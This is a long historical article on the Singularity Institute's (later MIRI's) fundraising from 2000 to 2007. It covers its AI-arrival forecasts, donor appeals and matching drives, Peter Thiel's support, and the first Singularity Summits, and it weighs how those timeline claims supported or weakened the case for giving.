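# Timeline claims in the Singularity Institute's fundraising and at the Singularity Summits, 2000 to 2012

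## The Singularity Institute, its donors and the three claims it made to them

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American charity that set out to create machines more intelligent than people, and later to make sure such machines would be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded it in Georgia on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. Most of its money came from individual donors, whom its staff solicited through online appeals. From 2006 to 2012 the staff also ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. The Institute used "singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a co-founder of the Summit, used the word for a stage of accelerating technological change, and he gave that stage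 a date.

### From building AI to making it safe

At first the Singularity Institute planned to build a smarter-than-human AI itself. After it gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told readers of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". It would do this by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own design until it exceeded human intelligence. He also listed work on "Friendly AI", his term for goal systems that would keep such a machine benevolent, so the plan already included safety.

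The balance between the two aims shifted over the next twelve years. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, compiled for Timelines, traces the shift through the mission statements in the Institute's tax filings. Until 2006 the mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the Institute added the aim of fostering a research community, and in 2010 it put "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI first. In 2013 the mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and the Institute would build such a system itself only "as necessary".

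The Institute kept its older ambition for longer than the wording suggests. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff in February 2011. According to his published notes (Karnofsky 2011), they still hoped to assemble a team to build a Friendly AI, at a cost of perhaps several million dollars a year. When the Institute named a year, it may therefore have meant a target for its own work rather than an estimate of what other AI developers would do.

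Three people ran the Institute during the years of the big appeals. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. Under him, the Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, started the Summit and won the support of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Michael Vassar took over as president in February 2009. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Timelines credits him with making the Institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors.

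### The Summit

The Institute founded the Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel, and held the first one at Stanford University in May 2006. Later Summits took place in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* describes a typical programme as about 25 speakers over two days, with an audience of more than 800. Besides AI, the talks covered subjects such as regenerative medicine, personal genomics and economics. Speakers included the critics Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who spoke in 2006, and John Horgan, a science journalist who debated Kurzweil in 2008. The Institute therefore did not necessarily agree with the dates that speakers gave on stage.

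### Arrival, neglectedness and the value of an early dollar

The Institute based its case to donors on three claims. The arrival claim is about when human-level or smarter-than-human AI will exist. The neglectedness claim is that the problem of making such AI safe receives very little money and labour for its importance. The marginal-value claim is about how much good one more dollar would do, not the average good done per dollar so far.

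A few lines of the Institute's 2007 appeal contain all three claims, at least by implication. The life-extension blog Fight Aging! reproduced the appeal in *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*. The Institute predicts that "In the coming decades, humanity will likely create a powerful artificial intelligence". A supporter who had pledged $200,000 in matching funds calls the Institute's contributions "unique", and the Institute adds that a successful drive would help pay for its expansion that year.

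An early dollar may be worth more than a later one because few people are working on the problem yet. A researcher who joins a handful of others can take up an important question that nobody has touched, which the thousandth researcher probably could not do. This argument does not depend on a near date, but it does require the charity to have something useful to do with the extra money, a condition that GiveWell calls room for more funding. In February 2011, a few weeks after a successful drive, the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they named projects that might come to need it.

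The argument from lead time, by contrast, does depend on dates. Suppose that a theory of safe AI takes N years to work out, that extra staff cannot shorten those years, and that AI arrives in year T. The work must then begin by T − N. If N is 20, it must begin by 2010 for AI that arrives in 2030, but can wait until 2080 for AI that arrives in 2100. Nobody knows T, so the argument depends on how likely AI is to arrive at different dates. Starting a year later means finishing in N + 1 years instead of N, which does harm only if AI arrives between those two dates. A donor who gives for this reason therefore needs to believe there is a real chance that AI will arrive around the time the theory would be finished. A much earlier arrival weakens the argument, since the theory would come too late even if the work began at once.

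Early money may also bring in people and more money. If a community of researchers and donors grows by a fraction g each year, a dollar given to it now becomes (1 + g)^t after t years. A donor who instead invests the dollar at a return r has (1 + r)^t to give at the end. With g at 20% and r at 5%, the early gift is worth about twice the invested dollar after five years and more than fourteen times as much after twenty. The growth rate is only an illustration, and few movements could sustain it for long, but the argument is clearly stronger when the date is more distant. It also fits what the Institute did with its money. MIRI (2012) told donors in its winter appeal that it had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years.

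These reasons can add to one another, but a donor could accept one without accepting the others. All three assume that smarter-than-human AI will come at some point and that work done beforehand can affect how it turns out. Someone who doubted every near date could still give because the field was small or because it could grow, so a failed prediction weakens the lead-time argument far more than the other two.

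Timeline claims also come in different forms:

- A forecast gives the time when something will probably happen. At the 2007 Summit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called his talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", which points to 2016 on the condition that people make the effort.
- A deadline gives the time by which something must happen to avoid a harm. In Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), the target for creating AI is 2010, with 2005 as the better date, and one danger is that nanotechnology comes first.
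- An undated claim has no year that could prove it wrong. "In the coming decades" is an example.

The staff told Karnofsky that their mission was ultimately to get Friendly AI built before unfriendly AI. This goal implies a deadline without naming a year, and it can be urgent even for someone who has no idea when unfriendly AI will be built.

### Where the money came from

The most detailed outside account of the Institute's early finances is Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). Reinhart read Less Wrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009, and had no affiliation with the Institute. He had already pledged a donation when he began studying its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 to decide whether to give more. By the end he wanted to, so his praise for the Institute's efficiency deserves more caution than the figures he took from the filings.

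The Institute was tiny in its first years, holding about $32,450 at the end of 2004. Gifts rose sharply from 2006 because a few large donors arrived. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which made up most of that year's public support. Reinhart had expected a broad base of small donors and admitted that he "must have been out to lunch". He found that the Institute ran a surplus in every year except 2008, but that its reserves were too small to cover a year of spending. In 2009 the Institute reported a theft of $118,803, close to a fifth of that year's gross receipts of $631,794.

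For the following years ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives figures from the filings:

| Year | Gifts | Programme income, chiefly the Summit | Total revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |

Growth was less steady than it appears from the totals. Gifts fell by about 12% in 2011, and extra programme income made up the difference. The 2012 total includes $332,324 from the sale of assets, and the Institute sold the Summit that year. Comparisons between years also need care because, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), some supporters bought Summit tickets instead of donating, and the 2012 accounts included money for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation the Institute was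 then incubating.

Thiel remained the largest single source of money. The staff told Karnofsky that he had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had taken in over the previous year, or between a third and a half. Those figures were rough, and the 2010 filing reported higher total revenue, of which the same gift would be a little over a quarter. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists the Thiel Foundation among ten contributors who have each given at least $500,000. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans are also listed, and both put up matching funds in this period. The Institute's income depended heavily on whether a few large donors found its case convincing.

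The Summit brought in much less than the donors did, but it eventually covered its costs. The 2007 event cost $101,577. Reinhart dated the first surplus to 2010 and wrote that admission had been free until 2008. He was slightly wrong about admission, because Emerson (2007) was already selling tickets for $50 in August 2007, in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. Emerson described the price as low enough to attract a large audience.

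The Summit's role in finding new donors is less clear. After 2013, MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 that year how they first came across the organisation. Of about 35 who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's blog posts and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction, leaving about ten for all other routes, including the Summit. The survey covered only larger donors who were still giving after the Summit ended, so it may have missed people the conference attracted earlier.

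### The matching drives

Most of the Institute's big public appeals were matching challenges, in which major donors promise to match others' gifts dollar for dollar, up to a cap and until a closing date. The table lists seven of them. Where the records allow, the sums exclude the matching money.

| Drive | Goal | Raised | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Goal met |
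| 2007 | $400,000 | Under $200,000, or about $270,000 | Uncertain; recollections conflict |
| Early 2010, closing 28 February | $100,000 | $100,000 | Goal met |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | $125,000 | $125,000 | Goal met; $250,000 with the match |
| December 2011 | $100,000 | About $20,000 by late December | Interim figure |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | $70,000 during July | Interim figure |
| December 2012 to 5 January 2013 | $115,000 | Unknown | Final sum uncertain |

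The figures vary in reliability. The result of the 2005–06 drive comes from Timelines. The 2007 goal appears in Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007), but the totals in the table are what supporters remembered years later, and it is unclear whether the higher one includes matching money.

Khan (2010) copied out the terms of the 2010 challenge in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* on its last day, when the Institute was $11,840 short. A commenter in *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge* (2010) reported that donors had closed the gap. MIRI announced the next result in *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011). The only source for the December 2011 figure is the title of a Less Wrong post, and the only source for the summer 2012 figure is a reminder, *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). The last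 goal is the cap that MIRI set in its winter appeal.

### The state of the surviving sources

Many of these appeals survive on MIRI's website in altered form. The clearest example is the winter 2012 appeal, which now opens with a request for donations to "the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", although further down the staff say that they "will be changing our name" and in places still call themselves "SI". In the January 2011 announcement, MIRI likewise thanks donors under a name it adopted two years later.

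The substitution also appears outside the website. In one mailing list archive, Emerson writes in August 2007 from an email address at a domain that the Institute began to use only in February 2013. An older copy of another message, Yudkowsky (2001), *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, keeps the original web addresses. That copy is in an archive that software generated in November 2002.

None of these examples changes a date or sum of money. Even so, quotations should follow copies that others made at the time, such as those by Fight Aging! and Khan, where they exist. In texts from before 2013 that survive only in MIRI's version, "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" has usually replaced the "Singularity Institute" that donors read.

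## The founding appeals of 2000 to 2004

Yudkowsky first made the case for funding the Singularity Institute before it existed, in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he began in 1999. The document proposed a nonprofit that would pay for the creation of a seed AI. He later added a note calling much of it obsolete, mainly because he had come to think that a small private team might be able to do the work with fewer resources. The document is still the best record of where the Institute's first timelines came from and how he meant to raise the money.

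### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky set the 2010 deadline in *The Plan to Singularity* in order to beat molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build materials and machines atom by atom. He wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" and that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it. His argument has five steps:

1. Civilisation cannot stay as it is. In the end people either destroy themselves or create minds better than their own.
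2. Nanotechnology makes destruction likely. Yudkowsky thought that nuclear weapons had built-in limits that discouraged war, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked them. He expected powerful organisations to rush to develop such weapons and then to use them for blackmail or attack.
3. Nanotechnology is on course to arrive first. He gave it an even chance of arriving by 2010 or earlier, and put AI at 2020. Each estimate assumed that progress continued at its current pace and that none of the other technologies had arrived yet.
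4. AI is easier to speed up than the alternatives. He put uploading, the copying of a human mind onto a computer, at 2040, which was too far behind to win.
5. A smarter-than-human AI could remove the danger. He guessed that it would need only days to develop nanotechnology of its own, with which it would disable nuclear weapons and keep people from harming one another.

By these numbers, someone had to make AI arrive about ten years sooner. The 2010 deadline came from an estimate about nanotechnology, so a donor could accept it and still think AI was far off, as long as they believed money could bring AI closer.

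Yudkowsky's estimate was rough, and he admitted that he was skipping over where his figures came from. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had named 2015 in a 1995 article in *Wired*. Yudkowsky used expert guesses like this to estimate a 50% chance by 2012, then moved the date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He also found it hard to picture how war would come about. In a 1999 message to a mailing list, he had estimated that nanotechnological war would come before 2015 and that humanity's chance of survival was no more than 30%.

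He allowed about four years for the first AI program to gain a substantial number of users, and assigned the six years left before his 2010 deadline to everything else, including the seed AI. He thought it pointless to plan those later years in detail. Because the deadline determined the length of this second period, his schedule was not independent evidence for the 2010 date.

The argument depends most on its last step, which assumes that the AI will act in humanity's interest. Yudkowsky wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity they got. But building AI before nanotechnology would not protect people if a carelessly built AI were just as deadly, a conclusion Yudkowsky himself reached within three years.

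### Raising money for speed

Yudkowsky thought that a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity if they had unlimited time. More money was necessary because time was short. In *The Plan to Singularity* he described how the organisation would grow as funds came in, and he attached no dates to the stages:

| Stage | Money, by order of magnitude | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal status and a board, so that the organisation could accept gifts |
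| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers |
| Middle term | $10 million | Development teams, writers, a paid evangelist and conventions |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The Singularity, possibly before nanotechnological war |

He warned that even the number of zeros in these sums might be wrong. He wanted about $100,000 to begin work, with $300,000 available so the project could last three years.

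Yudkowsky expected the money to come mainly from Silicon Valley millionaires. Foundations might help at the start, but they usually tie grants to particular projects, whereas a rich individual could let the organisation spend the money wherever it did most good. The main strategy was to find at least one donor so wealthy that the staff could stop worrying about funds, a role Peter Thiel later came close to filling. Yudkowsky did not count on broad support, because he believed that even charities that seek small gifts get about 80% of their funding from a few large donors. He still wanted to accept small gifts because he thought they would do more good at his organisation than anywhere else.

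That belief rested on comparing actions by their expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability. In Yudkowsky's example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%, while another lowers those figures to 20% and 45%. The second action reduces the chance of war by 10 percentage points and the chance of the Singularity by 5, so if every other future counts as zero, it is better when the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. Yudkowsky concluded that the importance of an effort depends on how far it shifts the probabilities, whatever they are to begin with. This is an early form of the marginal-value claim, although he admitted that he had never done the arithmetic and relied on rough relative sizes.

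He also considered whether supporters should tone the message down to avoid causing panic. He answered "maybe" for introductory pages and printed material, but no for the more advanced websites, because hostile readers would accuse the group of plotting the end of humanity whatever it admitted. He proposed a rule for the introductory pieces, "invariance under the whole story". Writers could leave out alarming details, but readers who went on to the full account had to find the same risks, benefits and moral reasoning there, and should not feel lied to. Writers also had to believe everything they wrote. Under this rule, an appeal could omit a date as long as a reader who later learned it would not feel deceived.

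### A forecast that donors could move

By 17 October 2000, an introduction to the Singularity on the Institute's website included a forecast for the Institute's own AI. The staff's best guess was that the AI would exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". They called this only a guess, and "heavily contingent on funding levels".

*The Plan to Singularity* gave 2010 as a deadline, which Yudkowsky distinguished from the most likely date, but in the new forecast 2010 was among the most likely dates. He had reason to be more optimistic because he had decided that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he first thought. The forecast's earliest and latest dates also match the earlier document, in which 2005 was the preferred target and 2020 was the estimate for AI at the current pace. The staff did not explain the range, but a natural reading is that generous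 funding would bring the date close to the early end and poor funding would leave it near the late end.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who have studied predictions about AI, use the term "plan" for a prediction that anyone who carries out certain steps will reach a certain goal. The Institute's forecast was a plan in this sense, but an incomplete one, because the staff did not say how much money would produce which date. Donors therefore could not work out what a gift of $10,000 would achieve, and no one could later show that the forecast was wrong for a given level of funding. No such machine appeared in any of the forecast years, but the Institute could have replied that it never received the money needed for an early date.

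The condition also gave donors a powerful reason to give. If the year AI arrives depends on funding, a donor can bring it closer, whereas if the year is fixed, a donor can only hope to influence how AI turns out. Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to end death, and put the number of people who die each day at 150,000. By that reasoning, bringing the date forward by one day would save 150,000 lives, and bringing it forward by a year would save about 55 million. This calculation assumes that the AI is benevolent, and a faster project has less time to make sure of that.

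The forecast has since become evidence in a dispute over Yudkowsky's judgement. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, cited it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), along with the nanotechnology predictions, as an example of dramatic views held with too much confidence. He understood fear of nanotechnology to be a substantial part of why the Institute was founded. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was about twenty at the time, that the staff labelled the forecast a guess, and that he has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. But the staff were using the forecast to ask for money, and they put the most likely dates only eight to ten years away for a project that had barely begun, so the claim was less modest than its fifteen-year range suggests.

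### From hurrying AI to holding it back

Yudkowsky changed his mind about speed in stages. He later wrote, in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, that in 2000 he was only starting to investigate how to give an AI a morality, although he was working on the question full-time. By 2001 Friendly AI was part of the Institute's programme, but he was still in a hurry. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained that he had accepted the problem intellectually without feeling that failure could really happen.

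In late 2002, Yudkowsky looked back at his AI proposals from 1997 and saw that, to the extent they were coherent, they would have ended in catastrophe. He decided that he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build an AI safely.

In doing so, Yudkowsky gave up the race argument, which people who oppose delay often make: if a careful project slows down to work on safety, a careless one will overtake it. He wrote that he used to say such things too, but that being the best of the available projects does not make a project safe. The chance of a good outcome from a project's own AI is the chance that it finishes first multiplied by the chance that its AI is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that hurrying raises the chance of finishing first from 30% to 60% but lowers the chance that the AI is safe from 50% to 10%. The chance of a good outcome then falls from 15% to 6%. In 2000 Yudkowsky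 had argued almost entirely about the chance of finishing first.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on the essay. He thought that anyone working on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to build one first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in being first unless one knows that the plan leads to a good outcome. A third suggested that a finished theory of safety might be combined with an AI built by someone else.

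If Legg's second point was right, donors would have to pay for faster work or for some way of slowing the other projects down. Yudkowsky's essay shows that speed without safety is worthless, but it does not show that a slow and careful project can finish in time.

He wrote this account six years later, and people tend to remember their changes of mind as neater than they were. The Institute's 2004 newsletter confirms the main change, since the staff had by then made caution a formal policy. However, Garfinkel pointed out that when Yudkowsky discusses his early mistakes, he writes mainly about how long he took to appreciate the danger of AI, and not about his failed forecasts or his confidence in his own technical ideas. The change of mind therefore better explains why the Institute stopped promising speed than why it stopped giving dates. The new policy may partly explain the missing dates.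 A team that will not build until it has a theory of safety cannot easily say when it will finish, because nobody knows how long the theory will take. But the Institute could still have given dates for AI built by others.

Yudkowsky recalled that both lay audiences and AI researchers wanted to see code. Without it, they would give some credit for "I'm ready to write code, just give me the funding", but someone who said he was not ready immediately lost status. Potential donors were part of the same audience.

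### The newsletter of May 2004

The Institute's first newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, appeared on 18 May 2004, soon after Emerson took over as executive director. In it, Emerson (2004) announced a $10,000 matching challenge. He was still looking for major donors to put up the matching money, and one supporter had pledged the first $2,000. Once the pledges were complete, the drive would run for 90 days and could raise $20,000 with the match. All of it would go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, so he could continue his research on Friendly AI.

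This was far less than the millions in the plan of 2000, but it suited the organisation's size. Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* found that the Institute's grants in 2002, 2003 and 2004 all went to Yudkowsky for work related to AI. Emerson's list for March and April 2004 has nine donors, named or anonymous. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, another supporter gave $1,200, and the other gifts were between $10 and $200. If the monthly donors paid in both months, the total was $9,160, and the two largest gifts made up about 90% of it. Yudkowsky had correctly expected a few people to provide most of the money, although none of them was yet a Silicon Valley millionaire on the scale he had hoped for.

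Emerson wrote that the Institute planned to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, using a theoretical framework that was "close to completion". That phrase refers only to the design theory for a seed AI. On the theory of Friendliness, Emerson reported "strong progress" but also a great deal of work still to do. The unfinished Friendliness theory was holding the project up, because the Institute's policy was not to start a project that might threaten humanity's existence until it had proof that the net result would be good for everyone.

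*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), from the same month, shows how unsettled that second part was. It set out Yudkowsky's view at the time of what a Friendly AI should aim at. He joked that the information should stay reasonably current until late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight". In an update he reported that the insight had taken two days, though he thought the text was still nearly right. The theory could hardly have been close to a proof when its goal was changing from week to week.

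The newsletter contains no arrival date and does not mention nanotechnology, the source of the original deadline. The only project the staff called "urgent" was a website about the failings of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because of the release of the film *I, Robot* that July. They explained that they concentrated on AI because they expected it to arrive before brain-computer interfaces and thought a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance it. They still showed some of the old interest in speed, writing of accelerating the Singularity as well as protecting it.

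The appeals also still gave donors a reason to hurry that did not depend on a date, so no particular year could refute it. Emerson advertised an essay on why "Moore's Law is no friend to Friendly AI research". Moore's Law is the long-running trend for computing power to double every couple of years. In *The Plan to Singularity* Yudkowsky had speculated that enough computing power might make up for a poor understanding of intelligence. If that is true, cheaper hardware makes it steadily easier to build a dangerous AI by brute force but does little for the theory of how to build a safe one. A passage he wrote in December 2002, quoted by a reader under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also ends with Moore's Law ticking on.

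Emerson based his case for giving on leverage. He argued that intelligence determines how well people solve problems, so greater intelligence would make every humanitarian problem easier to solve, including Alzheimer's disease and AIDS. He concluded that the Institute offered "the rare opportunity for rational philanthropy". The argument shows that success would be valuable, but not how much one more dollar would raise the chance of success, which is what Yudkowsky had told donors to look for. Anders Sandberg of the think tank Eudoxa gave the neglectedness claim some outside support when he called the Institute one of the few organisations studying how to design the motivations of intelligent systems.

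Emerson also linked to an essay on why even small donations mattered. In an undated appeal, the Institute's staff gave one reason, based on American tax law. A public charity must get at least 10% of its support, and preferably a third, from the public. One donor's gifts count towards this share only up to 2% of the charity's total support over four years, while smaller gifts count in full. At the 10% minimum, each dollar from small donors allows roughly nine from large ones, and at one third it allows two. Yudkowsky had looked at this problem in 2000 and decided that it would not arise. The rule gave small donors an unusually concrete reason to think each extra dollar mattered, but only if large donors had more to give and the charity was near the limit.

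The challenge reportedly raised $35,000 over three months, slightly more than the Institute held at the end of the year. The announced terms allowed for only $20,000, so either the terms changed or supporters gave more than the match covered. The Institute could evidently raise money from its existing supporters without naming a date, but the result does not show that the new message worked better than the old one, because nobody ran the same appeal with a date in it.

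### A claim of readiness in place of a date

Dropping the date gave the Institute some protection, since it could no longer miss a target year and its staff were now making claims about their own research, which they knew better than anyone. The appeal also fitted the new policy. Telling donors to expect an AI in 2008 gives a charity a reason to start building before the safety theory is finished, while raising money for the theory does not. Donors also knew that they were paying for a few months of one man's work.

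But "close to completion" is also a forecast, and it was harder to check than a date such as 2010. Only someone who had access to the unpublished framework and could judge it could tell whether it was nearly complete, and the staff gave outsiders no milestone for measuring progress. Confidence in the design also lasted longer than confidence in dates. Garfinkel quotes a recruitment page from the same period on which Yudkowsky wrote that his newer theory would save time and might allow a project with fewer people, if they were brilliant. Emerson linked to that page when he invited programmers to apply. His statement that the team was not ready to build but was "close enough to begin forming the development team" reads like a compromise between the caution of late 2002 and an audience that wanted to hear about code.

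Donors could no longer judge timing, because the argument from lead time needs some idea of when AI will arrive and how long the theory will take, and the newsletter contained no estimate of either. A reader could conclude that the work was important without learning whether a gift in 2004 would do more than the same gift in 2006. The omission was probably fair by Yudkowsky's own rule from 2000, because the staff no longer believed in the plan that had produced the old dates. But Emerson did not mention the earlier forecast, and a reader who came across it would still have wanted to know what had happened to it.

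Without a date, much of the case for donating rested on Yudkowsky himself. In October 2004, subscribers to SL4, the mailing list where the newsletter had also appeared, discussed his lack of a doctorate in a thread titled "SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow". One thought it ruled out an academic career. Jeff Medina (2004) disagreed, noting that many journals review papers without knowing who wrote them and that the physicist Freeman Dyson had held professorships without a PhD. Medina added that Yudkowsky could take a doctorate, since students receive a stipend and support for their research, and that this might leave him better placed than he was at the Institute. If a university would have paid him to do the same work, a donation towards his salary bought less than it appeared to.

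## Peter Thiel's matching funds and the first two Summits, 2006 and 2007

In 2000 Yudkowsky had hoped to find one donor rich enough to end the Institute's money worries. The Institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in early 2005, and within about a year it had the support of Peter Thiel, who ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital. Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations in a drive called the Singularity Challenge. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the Institute's Wikipedia article, the drive reached its full $200,000, including the match, in February 2006. That was nearly six times what the 2004 challenge had raised.

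The staff said they would spend the money on more full-time employees, another research fellow and a public Singularity Summit at Stanford University. The Summit's keynote speaker, Ray Kurzweil, named dates much more readily than the Institute now did.

### The Stanford Summit of May 2006

The first Summit was a free one-day event in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium on Saturday 13 May 2006. Kurzweil's publicist, in a post collected in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, reported more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list.

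A month before the event, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to a mailing list under the title *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The organisers described the Singularity in the release as the creation of superintelligence "as technology accelerates over the coming decades". Kurzweil gave more exact dates. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means conversing so well that a judge takes the machine for a person. By the 2040s, he said, civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent". He based these dates on models of technological growth that he had used for more than 25 years. At the event he added that a $1,000 personal computer should have the power of a human brain by 2020, and that within 15 years life expectancy would be rising by a year every year.

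Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke next. The organisers had asked him how likely it was that networks of superminds would eclipse humanity in the next few decades. The blog post *short attention span theater* (2006) reports that he used his own cartoons to argue against Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), written by an attendee, says his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. This criticism is about how people reach their dates, so it applies to distant dates as well as near ones.

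The other doubters had different concerns. Sebastian Thrun, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the Singularity and talked mostly about Stanley, the driverless car with which his team had won a desert race the year before. He presented the car as the state of the art in AI, and the attendee thought he might be right. Bill McKibben, who appeared by video link from Maine, argued that people were less happy than they had been 50 years earlier. He also objected to the goal of living forever, an objection that did not depend on Kurzweil's dates.

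Yudkowsky's assigned question was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit, which can be answered without giving a date. In a newspaper preview of the event, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, he said the result could be "very, very good if we get it right" and just as bad if people got it wrong.

### What Stanford and a mixed panel added

Stanford gave the event a standing that the Institute could not have given it alone. The press release had the university's name in its headline. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, an interdisciplinary degree programme, hosted the event, and its associate director, Todd Davies, said in the release that some people regarded the Singularity as "unlikely, or even dangerous and undesirable". Universities don't endorse the speakers at debates they host, but people who had never heard of the Institute could reasonably infer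 that academics thought the subject worth a day of discussion.

The mixed panel had a similar effect, because people who distrusted Kurzweil's dates could still respect a meeting that put Hofstadter on stage straight after him. The Institute drew on this a year later, when Emerson quoted Hofstadter in the press release for the second Summit. Hofstadter had said that the idea raised profound questions "even if it seems wild", and that failing to examine what lay ahead "would be hugely irresponsible". He had also called the Singularity a "rapidly approaching cloud". The Institute now had a prominent sceptic on record in favour of urgency, although he had not said how fast the Singularity was approaching.

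Three days before the 2006 Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker seemed likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He thought the obvious person to do so was James Hughes, a sociologist who spoke at the 2007 Summit. The omission mattered to donors because regulation was an alternative to the Institute's proposal. Hibbard believed the Institute intended to build a friendly AI before governments could react, and he thought it very unlikely to succeed.

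A large audience did not prove agreement either. One attendee quoted in the round-up wrote that the loudest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views". *Is the singularity near?* rated Kurzweil as perhaps the most rigorous speaker after Thrun, but found little "science" in the ideas. Respected guests may also lend credibility to claims they do not accept, as the economist Robin Hanson worried before the 2009 Summit in a post titled *Singularity PR Dupes?*.

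In April 2006 Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the Institute "the principal driving force" behind the event. Emerson wrote to say that this was only "partially accurate", because it was formally a Stanford event that the Symbolic Systems Program had organised and the Institute had co-sponsored. MIRI later listed itself, Kurzweil and Thiel as the Summit's founders, and mentioned Stanford only as the first one's venue. The two accounts are compatible, since Stanford was the host but the Institute had raised money for the event and Emerson moderated it with Thiel. Still, the Institute had more to gain in 2006 from being one sponsor among several and later, once the Summit was well known, from having founded it.

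### An objection from a reader who would not give

Readers of that Fight Aging! post argued about whether anyone should support the Institute. One of them, Kip, quoted the Institute's website, where the staff still described their mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", more than three years after Yudkowsky had changed his mind about hastening it. Kip asked why people who feared a disaster would want to hurry it along. A commenter speaking for the Institute answered that the staff would build a Friendly AI only if research showed that it was viable, and admitted that parts of the website were four or five years out of date.

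Kip also objected to the marginal-value claim, writing that his contribution would be "so small as to be worthless", like one vote in a presidential election. The comparison is imperfect, because a vote changes nothing unless the result is a tie, whereas a few thousand dollars buys a few more weeks of research whatever other donors do. But the research may have a threshold too. If all that matters is whether a theory of safe AI is ready in time, a few extra weeks help only in the rare case where they make the difference. The gift's value is then a very small probability multiplied by a very large benefit, which is how Yudkowsky had told supporters to reason in 2000. Neither side estimated the probability. The Institute's commenter said only that he disliked "the lack of funding" and the shortage of gifted people working on the problem.

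### The $400,000 challenge

The Institute announced a larger drive in May 2007. Thiel pledged $200,000 in matching funds towards a $400,000 challenge, and promised $50,000 more if half the challenge was matched within 45 days. The money was to support a long-term research programme on what Boing Boing called "safe, stable self-improving systems". By then Kurzweil had joined the Institute's board.

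In the appeal, as copied by Fight Aging!, the staff wrote that humanity would "likely" create a powerful AI "in the coming decades", and called this an "urgent challenge". Thiel added that the ideas were "relevant now". Seven years earlier, the staff had forecast that the Institute's own AI would probably exceed human intelligence around 2008 or 2010. By May 2007, the first of those years was months away. The staff were now making a forecast about humanity in general rather than the Institute, and they gave a span of decades instead of specific years.

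The only deadlines in these terms were for the donors. If half of the challenge meant $200,000 in gifts, the early bonus of $50,000 added an average of 25 cents to each of those dollars. But any single donor's gift would release either the whole bonus or none of it, depending on whether the drive would have reached the target without that gift.

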